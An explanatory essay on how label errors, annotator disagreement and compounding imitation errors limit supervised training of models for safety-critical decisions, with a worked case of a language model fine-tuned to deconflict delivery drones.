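# Human-labelled ground truth for safety-critical decisions: how label errors and expert disagreement limit supervised alignment

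## How human-labelled decisions are used to train and test models

Human-labelled ground truth is a set of answers that people have supplied or approved and that developers use to train a model, test it, or both. "Ground truth" usually means whatever researchers treat as the correct answer, which can be an opinion, a rule's output or an actual outcome. An annotator is anyone who assigns a label, such as a crowd worker or a senior physician. In driving, air traffic control and emergency medicine, the answers are often actions. Each example describes a situation and lists a few possible actions, and the label marks one of them as correct.

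Hao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveAction*, a test of driving decisions built at the carmaker Li Auto, give a typical example. A car is travelling at 80.78 km/h on a road where its ideal speed would be 100. Construction work closes the lane ahead, and the lane to the right is clear. The model receives three camera frames and chooses between four actions:

- keep going straight
- change lanes to the left
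- change lanes to the right
- slow down and stop until the road clears

The labelled answer is to move right. Going straight is clearly wrong because the car would hit the roadworks barriers. Slowing down is more defensible, since many careful drivers would brake first and then look for a gap. But a model that chooses to slow down scores zero, the same as one that chooses to go straight.

Tactical actions are short-horizon decisions from a small set, such as accelerate, hold or decelerate. Supervised alignment trains a model to reproduce the choices that people have labelled as right, in the hope that it will also choose well in situations that nobody labelled.

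### Three uses of a label

The most direct use is as a target. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that already exists, usually one trained on large amounts of general text, and trains it further on pairs of situation and labelled answer. Write x for the description of the situation, y for the labelled action, and p_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters θ, gives to that action. Over N examples, training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

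L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

which is the average negative log-probability of the labelled action. If the model gives the labelled action a probability of 0.9, that example adds about 0.11 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Minimising the loss therefore raises the probability of whatever the label is, and because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, it takes probability away from everything else.

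The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the labelled action. It is the same whether the remaining probability is on a harmless action or a fatal one, and it does not account for the consequences of a vehicle or a nurse carrying the action out. A label also has the same effect on training whether the annotator chose it carefully or clicked it by mistake.

Reinforcement learning can also use labels, by rewarding a model for actions close to the labelled one. The model proposes several actions, a formula scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a driving model on an expert's throttle and steering in a simulator. They then refined it with a reward that scored how well it obeyed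 encoded rules from the UK Highway Code and subtracted the squared distance between the model's action and the expert's.

Suppose the only rule that applies is a speed limit, and the expert broke it with the throttle at 0.5. Copying the expert exactly scores −1. Easing the throttle to 0.2 scores 1.05 for obeying the limit, minus 0.09 for departing from the expert, for a total of 0.96. Without the rule term, the reward would be higher for copying the expert's speeding. On held-out simulated data, the best version of this second stage raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9% with imitation alone to 97.6%.

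The remaining use of labels is to test models. The standard score is accuracy, the share of test cases in which the model's choice equals the label. Some test cases have more than one acceptable answer. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 15 medical datasets, including one about where a patient should seek care, in which half of the 960 items are of this kind. For a patient whose arm had twice gone numb and recovered, both "see a physician within 24 to 48 hours" and "go to the emergency department now" count as correct. Waymo's driving dataset uses ratings instead of a single correct answer. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how raters score three possible paths for the car from 0 to 10, and a model does well by staying close to a path they rated highly.

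Accuracy measures agreement with the labels, so it measures correctness only as far as the labels are correct. The difference is easy to miss when training and test labels have the same source. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) uses labels from one source to train a language model to keep drones apart, to reward it and to test it. In a design like that, if a mistake runs through the whole dataset, the model learns it, the reward reinforces it and the test counts it as correct.

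### Where labels come from

DriveAction takes its labels from recorded driving behaviour. Li Auto's internal test users drove production cars in 148 Chinese cities, and the developers converted the drivers' use of the controls into discrete actions such as "change lanes left". Language models drafted questions and answer options about the scenes, and people screened them. The dataset contains 16,185 question-and-answer pairs from 2,610 driving scenarios. Hao and colleagues argue that an action taken at the wheel captures a driver's intention better than a label added afterwards, which seems right but limited.

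But reviewers edited the recordings to remove accidental steering and acceleration, abrupt stops with no obstacle in sight, and illegal moves such as crossing a solid line. The data therefore also reflects expert judgement about which behaviour was unreasonable.

The benchmark also records only one driver's choice per scene. The twelve models that Hao and colleagues tested matched the label 97.8% to 99.5% of the time on action questions about moving obstacles, but only 54.8% to 71.1% of the time on questions about changing lanes to make better progress. Hao and colleagues suggest that the models are too cautious. But overtaking a slow lorry is also a matter of taste, and comparing models with a single driver cannot distinguish a poor model from a reasonable one that drives differently.

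Hospitals also produce recorded behaviour. One dataset used by Du and colleagues contains the urgency levels that triage nurses entered on a five-step scale, where 1 is the most urgent. In one case, a 30-year-old man walked in with a burn, normal vital signs and pain of 4 out of 10, and the nurse recorded level 5. Du and colleagues call this a historical nurse label and warn against treating it as a clinical gold standard. The best of their 23 models matched the nurses in 40.4% of 1,000 such cases. Weakness in the models surely explains some of the disagreement, but the models also had less information than the nurse who saw the burn, because they received only a few numbers and the word "burn".

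A second source of labels is expert judgement made for the dataset. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested a symptom adviser from the health company Verily on 772 invented patients. Five physicians reviewed each case independently, without seeing the system's advice, and chose between urgent care, non-urgent follow-up and self-care. The most common choice became the label. This method gives several opinions per case, all based on the same information, which the annotators can later point to. However, because the patients were invented, the physicians' mistakes had no consequences for anyone.

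A written rule can also produce the labels. In another dataset that Du and colleagues use, the rule adds up three scores for a patient's eye, speech and movement responses and flags the patient if the total is 8 or less. A patient with scores of 1, 2 and 3 has a total of 6, so the label is "flag". The same scores always give the same label, which rules out inconsistent labelling. The rule can still be a poor guide to what to do, and Du and colleagues note that the flag alone does not determine how to treat the patient's airway.

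Finally, a label can be an observed outcome. Du and colleagues include a forecasting task in which the model is given ten minutes of a surgical patient's blood pressure and predicts whether it will stay below 65 mmHg for a full minute at some point in the next five. The label comes from the later readings, so no annotator has to guess. Human judgement is still needed to choose the threshold, but it plays a much smaller role than when a physician judges urgency.

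Outcomes may be the gold standard for judging forecasts, but they are much less satisfactory for judging decisions. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decision quality, points out that results depend partly on luck, so a sound decision can turn out badly and a reckless one well. For example, a driver can run a red light without hitting anyone.

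### Error and disagreement

Annotators often label the same case differently, and sometimes they all agree on the wrong label. Three different causes are possible, and their remedies have little in common.

Random label errors are mistakes that are independent across annotators and cases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with an annotator who is asked twice whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and answers "true" once and "false" once because of tiredness or distraction. These errors tend to cancel out. If five annotators choose between two actions and each is independently wrong one time in ten, the majority is wrong in fewer than one case in a hundred.

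Shared label error is a mistake that annotators make in the same way on the same cases. For example, if a recorded air traffic scenario shows an out-of-date altitude for one of two aircraft, every controller who labels it will wrongly judge them to be safely apart and choose "hold". If annotators are all wrong on the same tenth of the cases, the majority label is also wrong on that tenth, however many people vote.

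People can legitimately disagree about a decision without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose a medic is treating a badly injured patient who will probably die, while two others with better chances are waiting. Some medics would stay with the patient already in their care, and others would leave to save the larger number. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios around such conflicts and labelled each option by the value it expresses, such as fairness, sticking to protocol or saving the most people. An option is then correct only relative to a chosen value. The best model they tested, a version of Llama 2, picked the matching option more than 80% of the time whether it was prompted with a value or its opposite. Scoring against a single answer key would have counted one of these two behaviours as failure.

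Real annotators do not fall into such neat groups, so Chew and colleagues add a component for stable personal tendencies, such as a nurse rating everybody as slightly more urgent than colleagues would. These tendencies may cancel out across a varied group, but if everyone trained at the same hospital, they may instead produce a shared error.

Chew and colleagues also looked for these components in real data, using 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators each judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Errors clustered heavily on particular items and much less on particular people or sessions, which is evidence against assuming that mistakes are independent. However, the analysis counted annotators as wrong when they departed from the consensus. It would have counted a mistake that all four made as correct, so it cannot show how common such mistakes are.

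The same dataset offers one practical way to distinguish mistakes from real differences of view. The annotators wrote down their reasons, and two months later they judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. If annotators rejected their own label the second time, it was probably a mistake, but it may not have been if they still defended it. Agreement statistics alone cannot distinguish the two, because random error and legitimate disagreement both lower agreement, while errors that annotators share leave it high.

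### What is special about safety-critical decisions

Dangerous situations are rare, so most labels cover low-stakes situations. Waymo searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs for unusual and difficult scenes. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers rejected about 70% of those, which left roughly 0.03% of the total. If test cases followed the same proportions, a model could fail every difficult scene and still score 99.97%. Rarity also makes label errors more harmful. In a dataset with those proportions and a 1% rate of random mistakes, there would be about 33 wrong labels for every difficult scene.

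Undertriage (assigning too little urgency) can also do far more harm than overtriage (assigning too much). Telling someone with a heart attack to rest at home can kill them, whereas sending a healthy person to hospital wastes an afternoon and some money. In trauma care, the American College of Surgeons suggests tolerating about 5% undertriage but 25% to 35% overtriage, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*.

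Patwardhan and colleagues set similar limits in advance, requiring under 5% undertriage for urgent cases and under 30% overtriage. Verily's system overtriaged 11.0% of the cases where that was possible, but it failed because it undertriaged 6.9% of the urgent ones. Plain accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors, and neither does the standard fine-tuning loss. When the physicians' votes tied between two levels of urgency, the more urgent level became the label. This caution is sensible, but it means that some labels reflect a judgement about acceptable risk as well as about the patient.

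Often nobody can find out what the other action would have led to. The driver at the roadworks moved right, so the log doesn't show what would have happened if they had braked. In intensive care, this problem can affect most of a dataset. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors withdrew or limited life support, or another fatal event such as organ failure occurred, before anyone could see whether the brain would recover.

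For each patient who died after doctors stopped treatment, three to five experts reviewed the case and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues train on these estimates because counting every such death as a failure to recover would largely teach a model when doctors used to stop treatment. They don't call the estimates ground truth, since no later observation can confirm or correct them.

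## A worked case: training a language model to keep drones apart

Delivery drones that share low-altitude airspace have to speed up or slow down in flight to avoid each other where their routes meet. Aviation engineers call this tactical deconfliction. Sharifi and colleagues trained a language model to do it, and they published enough detail for readers to trace individual labels from the rules that produced them to the near-collisions in the final test.

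### Where the labels came from

Sharifi and colleagues generated the training data in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, using delivery routes over Frisco, Texas. Each scenario had 20 to 30 drones on four to six routes, with two merge points and one crossing. Some drones could reach about 45 m/s and others about 30 m/s. At every time step, the simulator recorded each drone's speed, position and action, along with the speed and position of the two nearest drones ahead of it. Collecting more than 38,000 of these records took less than ten minutes.

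A script turned each record into a written prompt asking whether to accelerate, hold or decelerate. To answer these prompts, Sharifi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba with extra training in mathematics. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. One pass through the data took about six hours on two graphics cards.

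They describe the target answers as "human-labeled actions", but a program chose all of them. It starts by checking whether the drone is farther from its next waypoint than a fixed safety distance. If so, it applies these rules:

- if no other drone is within the safety distance, accelerate when below the desired speed and otherwise hold
- if a drone ahead is within the safety distance, decelerate
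- if a drone behind is within the safety distance, accelerate

Closer to the waypoint, the drone decelerates if another drone is ahead and accelerates if the way is clear. If two drones are close enough to collide, the faster one accelerates and the slower one decelerates. If an action would break a speed limit, a final check replaces it with "hold".

These are reasonable rules of thumb, and Sharifi and colleagues designed them to imitate how a pilot or controller thinks. No controller looked at any of the 38,000 situations. Because there were no annotators, the researchers could not measure agreement between them, and they did not check whether controllers would choose the same actions.

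### Two labels, step by step

Sharifi and colleagues print an example prompt in which a drone is flying at 12.86 m/s, below its desired speed, and its next waypoint is 3,299 m away. Two other drones are ahead of it, 1,775 m and 1,549 m away, both flying at 25.21 m/s. The prompt describes the distance to the waypoint as "very long" and the distances to the other drones as "very safe".

The waypoint is far away, so the first set of rules applies. Neither of the other drones is within the safety distance, and the drone is flying below its desired speed, so the program selects "accelerate". The drone's top speed is 30.87 m/s, so the speed check doesn't change this choice, and "accelerate" becomes the label, which a controller would be unlikely to object to.

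The other published example is a closer call. A drone is flying at 34.98 m/s, slightly above its desired 33.44, and its next waypoint is 4,760 m away. One of the drones ahead is 502 m away and flying at the same speed. The label is "hold", which the rules allow only if the safety distance is less than 502 m. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a related study of the same airspace, uses 500 m as the distance at which two drones stop being well clear of each other. If the labelling program uses the same figure, the label would have changed to "decelerate" had the drones been three metres closer, though few controllers would see any difference between the two situations.

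### Labels that the prompt cannot explain

Sharifi and colleagues' program has a random step, although they call it deterministic. When two drones at risk of collision have equal speeds, the program picks one at random, with equal odds, to accelerate, and the other decelerates. Equal speeds are not especially unusual, as the second example shows. The prompt doesn't include the result of the random choice, so no model can match more than half of these labels on average.

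The coin flip works for avoiding collisions in the simulator because one flip decides what both drones do. But the training data splits the pair into separate examples, and each label records only one drone's action. If a model learns from these examples that both actions are equally likely, and then decides for each drone separately, the drones will make the same choice half the time.

The rule about drones behind has a similar problem. The main text describes a program that considers only the two nearest drones ahead, and the model is told in the prompt that there may be others behind that it has no information about. But the appendix includes a rule that makes a drone accelerate when another is close behind it. If that rule was active, identical prompts could have different labels, because a drone at its desired speed would be labelled "accelerate" if it had another close behind it and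 "hold" if it didn't.

It's unclear whether this happened. The printed record contains no information about drones behind, which suggests that the rule had no data to use. But Sharifi, Kim and colleagues use a very similar rule program and say that it accounts for the nearest drone behind. If the labelling program did too, some of its labels would be no different from random errors for the model, even though the program followed its rules exactly.

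### What the held-out test measured

Sharifi and colleagues first tested the model on prompts it had not seen in training, with labels from the same program. The original model matched 27% of the labels, and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) it matched 88%.

Picking one of the three actions at random would match the label 33% of the time on average, so the original model did worse than guessing, probably because of how it formatted its answers. Sharifi and colleagues cut off each response after ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted it as correct if it contained the labelled action. A model that began by discussing the traffic would be cut off before it named an action. Some of the improvement from 27% to 88% therefore probably comes from learning the answer format, although a model that learned only the format would still score well below 88%.

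They also report recall, the share of cases with a given label that the model found, and F1, which combines recall with precision. Precision is how often the model was correct when it chose a given action. Recall rises from 20% in the original model to 66% in the fine-tuned one, and F1 rises from 31% to 69%. Oddly, both models have a precision of exactly 75% and a recall of about three quarters of their accuracy.

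This would happen if the scoring software put all wrong answers into a fourth category and averaged over all four. The three real actions would each have a precision of 100% and the fourth would have 0%, which averages to 75%. The same averaging would reduce recall by a quarter. If this guess is right, recall and F1 add almost nothing to the accuracy figure. They don't show how many of the 12% of wrong answers were "accelerate" where the label was "decelerate", which is probably the most important thing to know about those errors.

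### Reinforcement learning on the same labels

Sharifi and colleagues also trained a second version of the model with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average of the four and less likely if it is below. A limit on the size of each change keeps training stable.

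This version matched 53% of the held-out labels, with a recall of 40% and an F1 of 50%. Its reward has two parts, both of which compare the response with the program's label. The first is +0.5 if the action matches and −0.5 if it doesn't, and the second measures how similar the text of the response is to the text of the correct answer. Nobody expressed any preferences, although Sharifi and colleagues describe GRPO as preference-based and conclude that direct training on labels gives a stronger signal than relative preferences.

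Both versions learned from the same labels, so the comparison is between two ways of using them. SFT shows the model the right answer every time, while with GRPO the model has to produce the right answer itself before the reward can reinforce it. Sharifi and colleagues sampled only four responses per prompt for GRPO because of limited hardware. If each response has a 27% chance of being right, all four will be wrong for about 28% of prompts, and the part of the reward that checks the action will then be the same for all of them. They also used a learning rate 20 times smaller for GRPO. I don't think we can conclude much about preference training in general from the gap between 88% and 53%.

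When a drone should slow down, the text-similarity part of the reward makes the total reward higher for recommending that it speed up than for recommending that it do nothing. Both wrong actions get the same −0.5, but "accelerate" differs from "decelerate" by only two letters. The full sentence recommending "accelerate" is therefore about 95% similar to the correct answer, while the one recommending "hold" is about 76% similar.

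### What happened in simulated flight

In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change the situations it must handle next. Sharifi and colleagues had the language model control ten drones in three new scenarios, while the labelling program controlled the rest. They counted near mid-air collisions, which Sharifi, Kim and colleagues define as two drones coming within 100 m of each other. A flight succeeded if the drone finished without one.

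The table gives the success rate and its standard deviation over ten episodes, with the average number of near-collisions per episode in brackets.

| Scenario | Original model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 ± 0.38 (3.5) | 0.77 ± 0.29 (1.0) | 0.57 ± 0.31 (1.7) |
| B | 0.20 ± 0.56 (3.4) | 0.62 ± 0.36 (1.9) | 0.27 ± 0.22 (3.0) |
| C | 0.05 ± 0.58 (4.0) | 0.52 ± 0.37 (1.9) | 0.42 ± 0.29 (2.3) |

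Fine-tuning helped, but a model that matched 88% of the labels still failed on 23% to 48% of its flights, far too many for a real delivery service.

Ten episodes are also too few for fine comparisons. A rough 95% interval for SFT's 0.52 in scenario C runs from 0.26 to 0.78, so the data can't show whether SFT was really better than GRPO there. The spread of 0.58 reported for the original model must be a mistake or a measure of something else, because ten fractions between 0 and 1 that average 0.05 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.23.

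Near-collisions don't fully explain the failures either. In scenario C, the SFT model averaged 0.8 near-collisions per episode between two of its own drones and 1.1 between one of its drones and one flown by the program. So at most 2.7 of its ten drones were involved in a near-collision, but 4.8 failed. The other failed drones may never have reached their destinations.

Sharifi and colleagues don't report how often the labelling program has near-collisions when it flies all the drones itself, so we can't tell how much of the model's failure comes from errors in copying the program and how much comes from the program's own flaws.

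In a related study, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues used a similar rule program to fly 20 drones through the same airspace for 300 episodes. With a mixture of fast and slow drones, there were 0.77 near-collisions per episode, and an average of 18.53 drones succeeded (93%). With only fast drones, there were 0.53 near-collisions and 19.42 successes (97%). Both success rates are well above the language model's best. The traffic was lighter, though, and the two rule programs may not be identical, so the real gap between teacher and student could be smaller.

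The rule program was not especially good at keeping drones apart. In the mixed fleet, all of its near-collisions happened at the intersection and none at the merging points, which suggests a weakness in the rules. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues also trained controllers without labels, by trial and error, penalising them for flying too close to another drone. These controllers had 0.22 near-collisions per episode in the mixed fleet, 71% fewer than the rules. A language model that matched every label from a program like this one would reproduce its weakness at the intersection and still score 100% on the held-out test.

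### Why small errors grow

A model that copies recorded decisions has learned from situations that its teacher got into. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation that the teacher would have avoided. For example, a drone that slows down too late may end up 120 m behind another one, a distance for which the training data has few examples. The model is then more likely to make a second mistake, which may lead to an even less familiar situation.

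Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose that an episode has T decisions and that each one costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the model disagrees with the teacher, averaged over the situations that the teacher encounters. If J is the expected total cost of an episode, then

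J(model) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because there are T opportunities to make a first mistake, and a mistake can spoil up to T decisions. It makes no assumption about how the model behaves in situations the teacher never reached, so it has to cover the worst case. Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the gap between the model's performance and the teacher's does grow this fast. The bound only limits how much worse the model can be than the teacher, so a model trained on a bad teacher can still perform badly.

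In an episode of 240 decisions, about the length of those in the related drone study, a model that agrees with its teacher 99.9% of the time would get 0.24 decisions wrong on average if each mistake affected only one decision. If the model could never recover from its first mistake, it would be off course for about 27 decisions on average, compared with the 57.6 that the bound allows.

With the drone model's 12% error rate, the bound is 6,912, which is useless because the total cost can't exceed 240. For an episode of this length, the bound is informative only if accuracy is above 99.6%.

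Actual flights went much better than the worst case. Successful flights under the SFT model lasted 5.7 to 8.1 minutes on average. At one decision every three seconds, the interval in the related study, a flight would involve about 110 to 160 decisions, and a 12% error rate would mean 14 to 19 departures from the teacher. Since 77% of flights in scenario A succeeded, most departures must have been harmless or easy to correct. For example, holding speed on an empty stretch of route when the label is "accelerate" delays the drone by a few seconds at most.

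Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar situations were part of the problem. In the training data, the rule program flew every drone, so the model never learned how to deal with another drone that flies like itself. Ten model-controlled drones and at least 15 others form 45 pairs in which the model controls both drones and at least 150 mixed pairs. In scenario A, the SFT model had 0.7 near-collisions per episode between its own drones and 0.3 in mixed pairs, so the rate per pair was at least seven times as high between its own drones. In scenario C it was between two and four times as high. This is only suggestive, because some pairs are more likely to meet than others.

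### Undoing the mistakes

A more direct way to test whether earlier mistakes cause later ones is to correct them as the model goes along. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*. They transcribed 36 radio exchanges between a pilot and air traffic controllers during a sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay, then had nine language models play the controller. At each turn, the model saw the conversation so far, with its own earlier replies in one condition and the real controllers' replies in the other.

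They also tried five sets of instructions, from a few lines to a long script. With the long script and an example conversation from another flight, the models' replies scored 0.159 out of 1 for word overlap with the real controller's. With the same script and the true history, the score rose to 0.224, and all nine models improved.

A model would answer "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and one "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely. In one example, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to hand the aircraft over to Hayward Tower. When given the true conversation history, it gave the correct handover and frequency. The script probably started this pattern, because it requires "Roger" as the full reply to about 15 kinds of radio call.

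The effect was much weaker elsewhere. With the simplest instructions, the true history made no difference. The average gain over all five sets was 0.010, which is not statistically significant. So errors can build up badly in a long conversation, but they don't always.

The true history did not make the models better controllers overall, either. An AI judge rated them slightly lower, and their score for avoiding invented information dropped from 2.9 to 2.4 out of 5. The real controller had mentioned winds and pressure settings, and the models started to do the same but made up the numbers. The test covers only one flight, with a pilot whose words were fixed in advance. A real pilot would have questioned some of the replies, which might have stopped the loop.

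### Collecting labels where the model goes

Permanently correcting the history is not an option in real use, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. But developers can collect labels for the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the teacher at work and train a first model on the recordings.
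2. Let the model act, and ask the teacher what they would have done in each situation it reaches.
3. Add these answers to the dataset, train a new model on all of it and repeat.
4. Keep whichever model does best on validation data.

With enough rounds, the bound improves to

J(model) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best single model on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately. If a teacher can usually repair a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow in proportion to T². A drone flying slightly too fast on an open route is an example of the first case, and one that is 101 m from another drone and closing quickly is close to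 the second.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that these guarantees also require the model to have low error in the situations it visits, and that they don't promise good results from limited data.

DAgger would add little labelling time for the drone model. The teacher is a program that labelled 38,000 situations in under ten minutes, so it could just as easily label the ones that the fine-tuned model gets into. Sharifi and colleagues trained on one fixed dataset instead, and DAgger seems to me the most obvious improvement to try. It wouldn't fix a bad rule in the program, because the program would apply the same rule to the new situations.

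Human teachers are slower and more expensive, so later versions of DAgger use them less. ThriftyDAgger, which the survey describes, calls on the expert only when a situation looks new or risky, so it depends on recognising such situations. In HG-DAgger, the expert watches and takes over when necessary. This also avoids a problem with frequent switching between model and expert. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains that the switching can make a system oscillate, which makes it hard for a person to give useful corrections.

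Researchers now use the same idea to train language-model agents, usually with a stronger model as the teacher. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes turns by the student and the teacher, and trains the student on the teacher's answer at every turn. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student starts a programming task and the teacher takes over at a random point. The teacher then has to finish the task despite any mistakes the student has made.

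### When copying is enough

Later work shows that the T² bound is often too pessimistic about plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study models trained with the same negative log-probability loss as SFT. If the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, and the model is capable of representing the teacher exactly, then with probability at least 1 − δ

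J(model) − J(teacher) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J is still a cost, n is the number of recorded episodes, R is the most that a whole episode can cost and |Π| is the number of possible models that training chooses between. The number of decisions per episode doesn't appear. It can still matter indirectly, because longer episodes may have a larger R or need a more complicated model.

The improvement comes from looking at whole episodes. The older argument adds up disagreements one decision at a time and multiplies them by the damage each could do. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the model departs from the teacher anywhere in an episode, and a departure can do at most R in damage. The earlier bound still holds, so a given error rate per decision can be as harmful as Ross and colleagues said, but making that rate very low takes fewer recordings than people thought.

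*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had shown that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid error that grows with the square of the number of time steps, even if it can question the teacher as it learns. Foster and colleagues trace the difference to whether the model has to learn separate behaviour for each time step. A language model uses the same parameters at every step, so the more favourable result applies. They show that, in this case, questioning the teacher gives no general advantage over copying recordings.

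However, the drone labels may violate both of their conditions. Because the program uses coin flips, it doesn't always do the same thing in the same situation. And if it reacts to drones behind, which the prompt leaves out, no model that receives only the prompt can represent it.

That second failure makes the error depend on length again. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no available model matches the teacher exactly, this kind of training can produce an error larger than the best achievable by a factor that grows with the number of steps. The same limit applies to any method that adds up a loss over individual steps, including DAgger-style methods.

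In practice, DAgger still seems to help. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walking robots to copy a teacher that had complete information about the robot's state, while the robots had only a few recent images. As episodes lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, the relative loss in performance grew strongly for plain copying and more weakly for DAgger. The drone model would be in a similar position if its teacher could see behind the drone.

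Random mistakes by the teacher can be even worse for plain copying. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher who takes a random wrong action with probability η at each step, and a learner that is meant to perform as well as the teacher would without these mistakes. The number of recorded episodes the learner needs grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T + 2), where T is the number of decisions per episode. For 240 decisions and a 1% mistake rate, the formula gives about 11 times as many episodes as it does with no mistakes. At 5%, it gives about 250,000 times as many, roughly because almost no recording of that length is free of mistakes.

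If the learner can instead question the same unreliable teacher in the situations it reaches itself, the number of rounds it needs grows only with T². Sriraman and colleagues also cover the more realistic case where the teacher's error rate is unknown. Errors must then be rare enough that the right action is still the teacher's most likely answer in every situation. An occasionally distracted controller would meet that condition, but a rule that is wrong at an intersection would not, because it gives the same wrong answer there every time.

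## Why experts label the same situation differently

Two experts can label the same case differently because one made a mistake or had information the other lacked. They may also have different working habits or weigh the possible harms differently, and either might give a different answer next week. It makes sense to correct a mistake, but if a doctor worries more than colleagues do about missing a heart attack, changing that doctor's label to match theirs only replaces one set of priorities with another.

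Air traffic control is a good place to study why experts' labels differ, because researchers can show a controller the same traffic several times in a simulator. When two aircraft are on course to come too close together, controllers call it a conflict. A controller can usually resolve one safely in several ways, by turning either aircraft or changing its speed, and by sending it in front of the other or behind.

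### Slips and missing information

Westin's doctoral thesis *Strategic Conformance* (TU Delft, 2017) analysed hundreds of simulated conflicts, most of which took one or two instructions to resolve. But in one experiment, 7 of the 56 solutions took three or more. Westin excluded these because they probably began with a failed attempt that the controller then had to fix. A dataset that recorded only each controller's first instruction would include those failed attempts as correct answers.

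Seven in 56 is a rough estimate of how common slips are, because some of these controllers may have adjusted deliberately and a slip that needed no rescue wouldn't be counted. Experience didn't obviously help, since experienced controllers produced three of the seven cases in 20 attempts and trainees four in 36.

Westin also has some evidence that the information people see may affect their decisions. Nine trainees resolved conflicts with two versions of a display that marked the headings an aircraft could not safely take. One version showed these headings only for the aircraft's current speed, so trainees had to scroll to check other speeds, while the other showed them for every speed at once. Trainees tended to change speeds more often with the fuller display, but the difference was not statistically significant, and three of the nine trainees accounted for most of it.

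Both displays gave access to the same facts, so the trainees' decisions may have changed because the facts were easier to see on one display than on the other. Westin warns that a profile of a controller's preferences may stop being valid when the interface changes. The same warning applies to labels that experts produce on one screen and developers use to judge decisions made on another.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

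The MUFASA project tested whether air traffic controllers would accept advice from software that solved problems exactly as they did. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports early results from its experiment with 16 controllers at Shannon in Ireland, three of whom were still finishing their training. Westin's thesis gives the full method.

In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts by hand in 16 two-minute scenarios. These were four traffic situations, each shown four times with the map rotated and the entry and exit points renamed. The researchers then spent two weeks turning the solutions into scripted advice. In the fourth week, the same controllers met the same traffic again, and a box on the screen offered advice, presented as automated, that they had 15 seconds to accept or reject. Half of the advice repeated the controller's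 own earlier solution, and the other half was a colleague's different but safe solution to the same conflict.

Air traffic controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page about the follow-up project. Westin's thesis gives 64 (25%), which fits the other totals reported there. The controllers also rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised the replays as their own work.

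In their 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn explain that the replayed advice mixed exact copies of a controller's solutions with averages of their several solutions to the same situation. A controller may therefore have rejected a solution they had never quite used, which is one reason it would be premature to conclude that a quarter of controllers' labels are unreliable.

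The researchers also encouraged controllers to find solutions they preferred, telling them that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best way to do it. If a controller knows two good solutions, rejecting one when it is offered as advice doesn't mean that choosing it earlier was a mistake. Controllers may also have improved with practice, because the manual session always came first.

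They may instead have distrusted automation, or disliked advice from anybody. The follow-up tested this by telling five experienced controllers that some advice came from a human controller and some from a machine. They accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, which left too few rejections to compare. They still rated the "human" solutions as safer and more like their own, even though the "machine" solutions were identical.

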